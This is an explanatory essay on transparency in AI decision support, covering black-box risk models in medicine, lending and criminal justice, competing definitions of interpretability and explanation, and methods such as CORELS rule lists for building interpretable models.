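# Transparency in AI decision support and the case for interpretable models

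## Decision support systems and the black-box problem

Decision support systems are computer programs that give a prediction, score or recommendation to a person or organisation making a decision. Doctors use them to spot patients who are getting worse, banks use them to judge loan applications, and courts and parole boards use them to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Many of these programs now use machine learning, in which a computer works out a formula from records of past cases. Often nobody who uses the formula can understand it, and the program is then called a black box. Computer scientists, philosophers, doctors and lawyers disagree about whether black boxes should be used in decisions that can lead to someone losing their health, liberty or home, and about what to do if they remain in use.

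### Advice and decisions

Epic, which sells patient-record software, also sells a model that computes a score for each hospital inpatient for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in American hospitals. When the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital, the staff get an alert, and a doctor or nurse looks at the patient and decides whether to order tests or start antibiotics. Lending can work the same way. A program estimates an applicant's chance of default from their income, debts and repayment history, and a loan officer considers that estimate along with the rest of the file before granting or refusing the loan.

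The same lender could instead fully automate the decision, using the score to send a refusal letter to every applicant above a certain risk without any employee opening the file. European data protection law gives people rights against decisions "based solely on automated processing", and American regulators make a similar distinction. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration leaves software outside medical device regulation only if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it.

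In practice, the line between supporting a decision and making it is blurry. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation within ten seconds adds little to the decision. Grote (2023) points out in *The Allure of Simplicity* that the balance between human and system also varies from system to system. A model that acts as a second reader of breast scans may be about as accurate as the radiologist, so when they disagree, neither reading is clearly more reliable. A model that predicts kidney failure from health records may weigh far more variables than any doctor could and be much more accurate. In that case, the doctor can formally overrule the model but has little basis for doing so.

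### Training and testing

The basic procedure is older than computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the records of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons. For each person he had 21 facts, such as the type of offence and the number of associates, and the outcome of the parole. Records in this form, with a row for each person and a named column for each fact, are called tabular data. According to *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955), Burgess worked out which groups broke parole less often than average and gave each parolee one point for every such group he belonged to. Of those with 16 points or more, 1.5% violated parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four points.

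Machine learning automates this step and carries it out on a much larger scale. A modeller chooses a type of formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these parameters to bring the formula's predictions as close as it can to the known outcomes in the records. A simple formula might have a dozen parameters, while a deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of small calculations, can have billions.

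A close match on the training records proves little, because a flexible enough formula can more or less memorise them. Modellers therefore hold back some cases, run the finished model on those and count the errors. Early parole research showed why this matters. Barkev Sanders built a table like Burgess's from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934, and the violation rates rose or fell steadily with the score. When Sanders scored 2,838 people released in the following six months, the pattern was erratic. A later check on 1,108 Illinois parolees found that, at every level of the score, they broke parole less often than the state's table predicted, because conditions had changed since the table was built.

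The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure of accuracy for models that rank people by risk. For a sepsis model, it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who went on to develop sepsis got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. For example, if two patients with sepsis scored 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis and a patient without it. The model ranks five of these pairs correctly (it fails only on 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

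Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, based on studies at three sites. The model did worse when outside researchers tested it on their own patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 across three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754. The second version did better in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, but it produced many false alarms.

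Those two findings are compatible, because the AUC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, and most patients never get sepsis. If 20 of 1,000 patients develop it, an alert that catches 16 of them and wrongly fires for one in ten of the other 980 will go off 114 times and be right 16 times, or about one time in seven.

A model that does well in one hospital may do badly in the next. Grote lists some ordinary reasons: the second hospital labels its data differently, treats different kinds of patients or uses different cameras. A more worrying possibility is that the model never learned medically relevant features. Grote cites DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) on deep learning models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the models relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. An accuracy figure from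 the original test would not have revealed this. Detecting it required finding out what the models were using, which is hard with a black box.

### Two kinds of black box

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that someone owns and keeps secret. A model can be both, but even a very simple formula is a black box if its owner keeps it secret.

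A lender might give one point for each missed payment in the past two years and two points for debts above half of yearly income, and refuse applicants with three points or more. Anyone could calculate this score by hand. But if the lender treats the formula as a trade secret, an applicant refused with one missed payment and large debts cannot tell which of the two mattered, whether paying off some debt would help, or whether a clerk entered a missed payment that never happened. Rudin thinks COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in American criminal justice, is a real example of a secret model that is probably simple.

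Publishing the lender's model would completely solve the problem of its secrecy. Publishing a deep neural network would help much less, since a reader can learn little from a billion parameters. Still, Rudin notes that outsiders at least know which variables a complicated public model uses and can analyse its parts, whereas they may not even be able to run test cases on a secret one. Secrecy can also encourage complexity. Outsiders could reconstruct a very short formula from its outputs, so a company that wants to protect its product has a reason to make the formula longer.

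An interpretable model, or glass-box model, is designed so that people can read how it turns inputs into outputs. The lender's formula would count once it was public. Rudin gives the example of a rule that refuses credit if any one of several conditions holds: a short credit history and at least one bad past account; at least four bad past accounts; or a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts in arrears. Such a rule could have hundreds of conditions, but a refused applicant would need to see only one that applied to her. That condition is sufficient for the refusal, and it comes directly from the rule, without a second model to approximate the reason.

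A post-hoc explanation leaves the black box unchanged and uses a separate method, after training, to explain its output. One common type, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its share in the result. In Grote's toy example, a warning of kidney failure is attributed 25% to advanced age, 20% to high blood pressure, 15% to high creatinine (a substance in the blood that doctors use to check the kidneys), and so on. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the outcome, as when a bank tells an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Researchers use the term fidelity for how closely either kind of explanation matches the model's actual computation, and much of the later argument depends on it.

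### How the field got here

For decades people made their scores by hand. By 1955 only Illinois routinely used parole tables like Burgess's, according to Schuessler, and the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment* dates their wider spread in criminal justice to the 1970s and 1980s. Physicians meanwhile developed hundreds of point scores of their own. The 1970s also brought expert systems, programs made of if-then rules that researchers collected from specialists. The best known is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives one of its rules in English: if the organism is gram-negative (a standard laboratory stain) and round in shape, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, that it is Neisseria. When MYCIN requested a fact about the patient, the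 doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed it, or HOW to see where an earlier conclusion came from. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, this feature began as a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe had added to display the current rule in programming code. The team realised that an English version would be useful to a physician, who has to answer for the treatment. MYCIN could show its rule but stored no information about why the rule was medically sound.

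Learned models took over gradually. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace readable models back to the linear regressions of the early nineteenth century and flexible ones to the neural networks of the 1960s, with methods that combine many small models following from 1990. They also describe a difference in working habits that explains much of the shift towards models that are hard to read. Statisticians usually limited a model's complexity in advance, while machine learning researchers let complexity vary and kept whichever model predicted best on held-out data, often one that nobody could read. Enthusiasm for deep learning grew after a deep neural network won ImageNet, an image recognition contest, in the 2010s. Interest in explaining such models took off around 2015, judging by web searches and citations, and DARPA, the US military's research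 agency, announced a programme on explainable AI in August 2016. The two best-known feature attribution methods are LIME, from 2016, which fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around a single case, and SHAP, from 2017, which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players.

### The dispute

Rudin wants interpretable models to replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Rudin argues that, for tabular data with meaningful columns, choosing a model people can read usually sacrifices little or no accuracy, so adding explanations to a black box addresses an avoidable problem. Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require those who introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same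 task. Rudin allows that some field may need a black box, but had not found such a field in years of work on health, criminal justice, energy and finance.

According to Grote, the prevailing approach is to keep the complex model and explain it afterwards. People who take this approach hope to keep any accuracy gained from the complexity while still giving the doctor or the loan applicant something to check. In medical imaging, for example, software can colour the regions of a scan that most affected the output, so a radiologist can see whether they include the tumour or only the corner of the film. Developers use the same tools to find faults before release. The explanations can be imperfect, but they must match the model's actual workings closely enough that people are better off relying on them than having no explanation.

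Others think that understanding the model is the wrong requirement. Grote, who favours interpretable models with some reservations, attributes this view mainly to Alex John London (2019) and to Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021). London argues that doctors already prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that patients do better on them. He thinks models should be tested in the same way, preferably in a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to care with or without the model. Durán and Jongsma focus more on the process behind a model: validation, checks that it still works under changed conditions, its history of use and the judgement of experts. Philosophers call the general position reliabilism, the view that proven accuracy, rather than understanding, justifies relying on a system. By that standard, a hospital might be justified in using a sepsis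 model that nobody can interpret, but not an untested one-page checklist.

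## What "transparency", "interpretability" and "explanation" mean

Some of the disagreement over black boxes comes from people using the same words for different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that machine learning researchers often called their models interpretable without defining the word, and that their reasons for wanting interpretability sometimes did not overlap. Rudin and colleagues (2021) complained in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* that papers on "explainability" were sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which made the literature hard to follow even for them. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that transparency can mean either a property of an AI system or what the people dealing with it know about it.

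Two invented hospital models make the differences easier to see. Both flag patients who are likely to be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. One is a scoring rule with five lines:

- aged 75 or over: 1 point
- another hospital stay in the past six months: 2 points
- arrived through the emergency department: 1 point
- creatinine above 2 milligrams per decilitre: 1 point
- ten or more regular medicines: 1 point

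The hospital flags anyone with three points or more. The other is a linear model with 10,000 inputs, covering the test results, diagnosis codes and prescriptions in each patient's record. It multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w* learned in training, adds up the products, and flags the patient if the total is above a threshold:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀₀

Researchers often call linear models interpretable because each weight applies to one input. Whether a particular linear model is interpretable depends on the definition used.

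### Definitions that describe the system

Lipton divides transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Anyone can do this with the five-line rule in under a minute. At ten seconds for each multiplication and addition, the linear model would take about 28 hours. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but few people would call 28 hours reasonable.

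Lipton suggests that there may be two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of a model and the other on the work needed for one prediction, because a large model can need little of that work. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, can have over a million endpoints if it is 20 questions deep, yet a prediction for any one patient needs only 20 answers. The linear model also needs less work than its size suggests if most of its inputs are zero for most patients. A prediction for someone with 150 entries in their record would take 25 minutes.

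In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) objects that following one calculation from start to finish is not the same as understanding the model. In some programs, the only path a person can trace might be the one that immediately produces an error message. A nurse who spent 25 minutes on one patient's score would have checked that score but learned little about how the model treats anyone else. Creel thinks people need to know how the parts of a system work together, and tracing individual calculations, however many, does not guarantee that knowledge.

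Decomposability comes closer to this. It means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The five-line rule qualifies, but the linear model is less clear-cut. Its inputs all have names, and each weight seems to show how strongly an input goes with readmission, but Lipton warns that such weights are fragile. The weight on flu vaccination, for example, can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 old people and 100 of 1,000 young people have had the vaccine, and that it halves the risk of a hospital stay for flu, from 20% to 10% in the old and from 2% to 1% in the young. Then 91 of the 1,000 vaccinated people go to hospital, compared with 38 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A model without age would give vaccination a positive weight, as if the vaccine were dangerous, while a model with age would give it a negative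 one. With 10,000 overlapping inputs, nobody can tell from a single weight which other inputs it depends on.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single best set of weights, although with 10,000 inputs this requires either plenty of patients or a penalty on large weights. Lipton noted in 2016 that researchers had no comparable understanding of how deep neural networks train. The five-line rule may do worse than the linear model on this criterion. If a committee of doctors wrote it, there is no training algorithm to examine. If a computer chose the five lines and the points, it had to search a huge number of combinations, perhaps with no guarantee of finding the best one.

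Lipton rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks, because a model can have one of these properties and lack another. A tiny neural network with five inputs and three intermediate calculations has only 22 parameters, so a person with a calculator could simulate it far more easily than a linear model with 10,000. Neural networks can also be more decomposable, because they usually work on raw or lightly processed data. To match their accuracy, a linear model often needs inputs that experts construct by hand, such as the ratio of two test results averaged over the past six hours, and the weight on such an input has no obvious meaning. Lipton and colleagues faced this trade-off in their own work on clinical records. Linear models are clearly better only in algorithmic transparency.

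A year later, Lipton (2017) made the same point more bluntly in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*. A linear model is interpretable in that it is simple, but it does not explain what in the world its predictions depend on. Human decision-makers are not simple, but they can often explain their actions by referring to how the world works.

Lipton treats post-hoc explanations separately from transparency because they can be useful without showing how a model works. People mostly explain themselves this way. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but the process that produced the reasons may differ from the one that produced the diagnosis. Such explanations can therefore mislead, as when a university says it rejected applicants for lack of "leadership" but the real cause was discrimination. For the linear model, software could list the ten inputs that added most to a patient's score. The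 list would be correct, but it would leave out 9,990 inputs, which together might matter more.

Creel's own scheme covers the whole computer system as well as the formula. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and the data. Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the others.

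The five-line rule is functionally transparent, since a doctor can read it on a card, but it can still go wrong on the ward. American laboratories usually report creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, with a normal result around 1, while laboratories in many other countries use micromoles per litre, with a normal result around 80. If the hospital switched to a laboratory that used micromoles and nobody converted the results, nearly every patient would get the point for high creatinine. Someone would have to look at the data from an actual run to find the fault, since reading the rule would not reveal it. Creel gives real examples of faults at these lower levels. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data on balloon-borne telescopes. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, found coding errors in standard software only by running the same model through two separate packages and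 comparing the results.

The linear model is harder to classify. Anyone who knows some algebra can describe the form of its algorithm, but Creel notes that people can know which class an algorithm belongs to without knowing the algorithm itself. For example, a doctor could know that a model multiplies and adds without knowing which patients it rates as high-risk.

Unlike Lipton, Creel counts some post-hoc explanations as a form of transparency. Creel says LIME gives partial functional transparency about a single decision, even though the black box never uses the simple model that LIME fits to it. In another of Creel's examples, Google researchers used an image-recognition network to generate pictures of what it had learned to call a dumbbell. The pictures included parts of arms, and the researchers suspected that none of the training images showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. Creel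 classes this as run transparency because it revealed something about the training data. These examples show that a partial view can be enough to find a fault, but it remains unclear how far a doctor should rely on an explanation that describes a different calculation from the model's own, which is Rudin's main worry.

According to *Data over dialogue* (2025), Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper distinguishes three sources of opacity: intentional concealment by the developer, the user's lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between calculations with very many variables and the way people reason. If a company sold the hospital the five-line rule but kept its workings secret, the rule would be opaque through concealment. If the company then published it, a patient who had never heard of creatinine might still find it opaque, but a nurse could quickly explain it. The linear model would remain opaque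 through mismatch, even to a statistician who had every weight on a spreadsheet.

This scheme is useful because each source needs a different remedy. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that adding explanations can help with illiteracy and mismatch, but that secrecy can be hard to overcome and is sometimes desirable. A tax office, for instance, may have good reason not to publish its formula for choosing whom to audit.

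### Definitions that depend on the audience

Burrell's illiterate user shows that opacity depends on the person as well as the system. The same rule can be clear to a nurse and opaque to a patient. In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys accordingly defined a process as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know all of its relevant elements. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) uses this idea to separate three situations. In shallow opacity, the people affected do not know how the system reached its output, but the institution could find out and tell them. In standard opacity, the institution's own experts do not know. In deep opacity, the experts could not possibly find out. A patient whom either hospital model flags without explanation faces at least shallow opacity. If the model is the five-line rule, that opacity is entirely the hospital's choice.

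Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if someone can explain or present it in terms people understand. This definition is not much help on its own because it doesn't specify what counts as understandable. They complain that researchers had been relying on "you'll know it when you see it", and their main contribution is a set of ways to test whether a system is interpretable.

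The cheapest tests, called functionally-grounded, involve no people. A researcher picks a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of inputs. By that measure, the five-line rule, with 5 inputs, is more interpretable than the linear model, with 10,000. The count is meaningful only if earlier experiments have shown that people understand shorter models better. Human-grounded tests use real people on simplified tasks. In forward simulation, a participant sees an explanation (which may be the model itself) and a new case, and has to predict the model's output. The right answer is whatever the model would produce, even if the model is wrong about the patient, so the test measures understanding of the model separately from its accuracy. In counterfactual simulation, the participant has to work out how the case would need to differ for the model to give a different output. Many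 people could do both tasks with the five-line rule after a few minutes' practice, but hardly anyone could do either with the linear model.

In application-grounded tests, the intended users do their real work with the system. Ward doctors would plan discharges with each model, and researchers would measure whether they made better plans or caught more of the model's errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest explanations by human experts as the baseline for comparison. These experiments are expensive, but they directly test what the hospital cares about, and their results could differ from those of cheaper tests. For example, doctors might simulate the five-line rule perfectly and still gain nothing from it, because it contains only facts they had already noticed.

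*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) treats how well people understand an explanation as independent of how faithfully the explanation reflects the model. For example, an explanation that named a single cause for every flag from the linear model would be easy to understand but would reflect the model poorly.

Research on how people explain things to each other supports the focus on the audience. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else they expected. This can make the question easier to answer because, as *Explainable AI* (2017) points out, the explainer only has to understand the difference between the two cases, not every cause. Suppose a doctor asks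 why the model flagged Mrs Jones and not the man in the next bed. Under the five-line rule, the answer might be that both are over 75 and came in through the emergency department, but only Mrs Jones had been in hospital earlier that year. Under the linear model, inputs with the same value for both patients cancel out, which could shorten the list from 10,000 to a few hundred.

A few hundred causes are still too many for an explanation. Miller's second finding is that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. The explainer selects a few causes, and Miller stresses that this selection is biased. Selective explanations are easy to use, but whoever writes the software has to decide what to leave out. A hospital could show the causes that doctors find most plausible and hide the one that would have made them suspicious.

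Miller also found that statistical generalisations are unsatisfying as explanations unless a causal explanation comes with them. A doctor can see from the five-line rule that an earlier hospital stay earned Mrs Jones two points, but not why people with earlier stays come back. MYCIN's rules also left out the causes. A model can therefore be completely transparent in Lipton's sense without providing the kind of explanation people usually want.

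Some philosophers conclude that nobody should call a model opaque without specifying for whom and for what task. Grote takes this pragmatist view and attributes versions of it to Zednik (2021) and to Nyrup and Robinson (2022). On this view, opacity is a problem when it interferes with someone's purpose. Zednik sets out what kinds of knowledge different stakeholders should have. For Nyrup and Robinson, a good explanation lets a particular audience draw the conclusions it needs for its task. The linear model may be transparent enough for an auditor who has a week to sort its 10,000 weights and look for inputs that stand in for race, but a doctor with two minutes per patient couldn't use the same list. Grote doubts that patients need explanations of individual outputs at all, because interpreting charts and statistics burdens them too much. Grote would rather have consent forms or the doctor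 tell them in general terms how the model works.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, disagree that explanation depends on the audience. They argue that philosophers of science already have good accounts of explanation and that even deep neural networks satisfy them. On one account, from the 1940s, explaining an event means deducing it from facts and at least one law. For the linear model, the facts are the patient's 10,000 values, the weights and threshold serve as the law, and the flag follows by arithmetic. More weights make the deduction longer, but it is still a deduction, so complexity never makes a model less explainable. It only makes the explanation harder to understand, and understanding does vary from person to person.

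Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. They give the example of a neural network that has learned to output the absolute value of any number, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. Someone who only cares about positive numbers can use the simpler explanation that the output equals the input. This explanation is local, because it covers only some inputs. Other interpretations approximate the original explanation, and those produced by LIME and SHAP are usually both local and approximate.

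One objection is that an explanation nobody can understand is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they do not yet understand, as students often do, and they accept that their view lets in many bad explanations. The dispute is partly about words, and a doctor who receives 10,000 weights is no better off either way. But if they are right, a more accurate model may be harder to understand but is no less explainable, so the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is at most a trade-off between accuracy and understanding.

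Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that people can read without a second model, while Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" for exactly the kind of work that LIME does. Rudin also holds that interpretability depends on the domain and has no all-purpose definition. For Rudin, an interpretable model has a form restricted so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. A lender might require that the predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise. A few inputs with whole-number points may be enough for hospital records, but a short list of pixels would not help a radiologist understand a scan. This makes comparisons across fields difficult. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how anyone could rank a model that uses few inputs against one that uses few typical examples, and on Rudin's view there may be no general answer.

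### Krishnan's objection and the reply

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that the search for a definition is a distraction. Krishnan's first objection is that the words are vague. Defining an interpretable algorithm as an understandable one does not help unless it is clear what people should understand. As Pedeferri (2021) explains in a summary of the paper, this could be the prediction, the inner workings that caused it or the reasons that justify it. Understanding one of these does not always mean understanding the others. If someone asks a colleague to justify an answer, an account of which neurons fired would explain what caused the answer but would not justify it, and a trace through a neural network has the same defect. Krishnan adds that, without an adequate account of interpretability, nobody can judge whether a technical feature such as a small number of inputs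 captures it.

People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as a justified decision or freedom from discrimination, and Krishnan argues that they can often get this without interpreting the algorithm. According to Krishnan, people who insist on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem itself. To find out whether either hospital model overlooks poor patients, for example, the hospital can compare how often the model misses readmissions among poor and rich patients. Reading the five-line rule might falsely reassure the hospital, because two points for an earlier hospital stay looks harmless, but poor patients may have had fewer stays because they could not get care. Comparing error rates would reveal this, and the method works equally well on a black box.

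The complaint about vagueness is fairly easy to answer. Lipton agrees that "interpretability" has no single meaning and concludes that anyone who uses the word should specify one. One such meaning, simulatability, is precise enough for a researcher to test by timing how long a person takes to work through a model's calculations. Erasmus and colleagues similarly reply that the existence of other solutions is no reason to give up on defining the term.

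The argument about aims is stronger, and Doshi-Velez and Kim give the best reply to it. They argue that people need interpretability when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty, which statisticians can measure. Nobody can list every way a complicated system might fail, or every kind of unfairness that might appear in the data. Developers may design a clinical model to lower cholesterol and overlook whether patients will keep taking the drug. Direct tests cover only the aims that someone has written down, so they can miss problems like these.

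Lipton describes such a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015). A model of the risk of dying from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively and more of them survived, so learning it would have improved the model's score on held-out records. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had been saving them. A doctor who saw the effect of asthma in the model could object before anyone used it. Krishnan could answer that a randomised trial might also have exposed the problem, but the trial would have put its patients at risk.

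This reply justifies less than advocates of interpretability sometimes want. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) accepts that an interpretable model need not be reliable, robust or trustworthy, and claims only that understanding a model gives insight into its weaknesses. Krishnan is right that when a hospital can state and measure what it wants, it should measure that directly. Krishnan does not claim, however, to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concepts. The pneumonia case supports decomposability more than simulatability, because nobody had to calculate a risk by hand to see that the effect of asthma was in the wrong direction. Someone could find a similar error in the 10,000-input model, but only by noticing one odd weight among thousands.

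### Official definitions

Standards bodies also define these words, but their definitions do not match the research usage or each other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), links each word to a question. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" it made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what that means to the user. NIST uses "explainability" for a representation of the system's mechanism, which is close to what Lipton means by transparency. It uses "interpretability" for the meaning of an output given the system's purpose, whereas Rudin uses the word to describe the model. A complete list of the linear model's weights would help with explainability in NIST's sense, but many computer scientists would use "explainability" for the post-hoc list of ten inputs.

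An earlier NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), fits the research better. Under its principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, the intended users should be able to understand these explanations, the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output. The report separates understanding from fidelity, as many researchers do. The definitions of Lipton, Creel and Miller don't include the fourth principle, which would matter to a hospital that applied the five-line rule to children.

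The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles treat transparency mainly as disclosure. Under them, organisations should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and, where feasible and useful, give them plain information about the factors or logic behind an output, so that people harmed by the output can challenge it. The international standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), similarly defines a transparent system as one about which relevant stakeholders can get appropriate information. It defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand.

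Under these definitions, a company could make a deep neural network transparent by publishing good documentation, even though the network would fail all three of Lipton's tests. The five-line rule would not be transparent if its owner kept it secret. Even if the rule were public, it might not be explainable in the ISO/IEC sense if the software showed staff only the total and not the factors behind it. The linear model's list of ten inputs could count as an explanation under ISO/IEC 22989, whose definition doesn't specify how much of the score those inputs must account for. A buyer who reads "transparent and explainable" in a sales brochure therefore cannot infer that anyone can follow the model. Legislators have added further wording, such as the European right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the American test for clinical software.

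### The definitions side by side

| Definition | What it is a property of | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (Lipton) | The model, given a person's limits | Time people as they calculate outputs by hand |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | Each input, parameter and calculation | Ask experts what each part means; retrain with other inputs and see whether the weights change |
| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | The training procedure | Look for a proof that training reaches a single solution |
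| Functional transparency (Creel) | A person's knowledge of the algorithm | Ask for the rules that turn inputs into outputs |
| Structural transparency (Creel) | A person's knowledge of the code | Ask how each part of the program contributes to the result |
| Run transparency (Creel) | A person's knowledge of one run | Inspect the data, logs and hardware |
| Opacity by source (Burrell) | The relation between owner, system and user | See whether publication or teaching would remove it |
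| Interpretability (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | A model or explanation, for a group of people | Run forward simulation tests or trials in real work |
| Contrastive, selective explanation (Miller) | An answer to someone's question | See whether it covers the contrast the person had in mind and gives only a few causes |
| Explanation for a stakeholder (Zednik; Nyrup and Robinson) | The relation between a person, a system and a task | See whether the person can do the task |
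| Interpretation (Erasmus and colleagues) | The relation between two explanations | Compare the new explanation with the old, and test whether people understand it better |
| Interpretable model (Rudin) | A model within a domain | Check its form against knowledge of the domain and the needs of its users |
| Explainability (NIST framework) | A representation of the system's mechanism | Compare the representation with the mechanism |
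| Interpretability (NIST framework) | The meaning of an output for its user | Ask users what the output means for their purpose |
| Transparency (OECD, ISO/IEC) | The information available about a system | Audit what the organisation discloses, and to whom |
| Explainability (ISO/IEC) | The system's account of its results | See whether it gives the important factors in terms people understand |

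## How interpretable models are built

Anyone can make a model readable by ignoring most of the data, but it will probably predict badly. The hard part is finding a model that is both readable and accurate. Rudin and colleagues express this as a general formula, in which a computer looks for the model with the lowest value of

average error on the training records + *C* × penalty for being hard to interpret

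The penalty depends on the type of model. It might count the rules in a list or the inputs in a score. The modeller chooses *C*, which sets how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. The modeller can also add strict requirements, for example that predicted risk never falls as age rises.

### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The user starts at the top and stops at the first one that applies. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years:

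1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Suppose Daniel is 22 and has two earlier offences. He is too old for the first rule, but the second applies, so the list predicts arrest. If a clerk had recorded one of those offences by mistake, correcting the file would move him to the last line, which predicts no arrest. His lawyer could also question the rules. For example, the list predicts no arrest for a woman of 20 with three earlier offences, but predicts arrest once she turns 21.

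The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it from data. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, designed CORELS to find the list with the lowest value of

share of training records misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Angelino and colleagues used a λ of 0.005 and 6,217 training records for their main rule lists for predicting arrest, so each extra rule had to remove at least 32 errors.

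Checking every possible list would take far too long. The arrest data gave about 122 candidate conditions, which can form almost 25 billion lists of five rules. CORELS avoids most of this work with a method called branch and bound. It builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest value that any list with the same beginning could reach. The first rule that applies to a person determines the prediction, so later rules cannot undo earlier mistakes.

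Suppose the best complete list so far has a value of 0.350. A partial list of two rules that already misclassifies 34.5% of the records has a value of at least 0.345 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.355. CORELS can discard it, along with the millions of longer lists that begin with those two rules. It also discards any rule that applies to less than a fraction λ of the records, since such a rule can't reduce the error by as much as the λ it adds to the list's value. When two partial lists contain the same rules in a different order, it keeps only the better order.

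Angelino and colleagues report that CORELS usually found the best rule list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. If that list predicts badly, the modeller knows that the problem lies in the data, the candidate conditions or the choice of a rule list, not in the search. But the proof covers only the training records. When Angelino and colleagues repeated the search on ten overlapping samples of the data, seven gave a list of three rules and the other three added a rule for people aged 23–25 with two or three earlier offences. Three of the lists would therefore predict an arrest for a 24-year-old with two earlier offences, while the other seven would predict no arrest.

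Decision trees are harder to optimise because they can branch in both directions after every question. Since the 1980s, most software has built them greedily, choosing the best first question, then the best question for each resulting group, without going back to change earlier choices. Rudin and colleagues compare trees for a standard test problem. CART, a greedy method from 1984, produced a tree with 16 endpoints that was right on 69% of new cases. GOSDT, a method that searches for the best tree, produced one with nine endpoints that was right on 73%.

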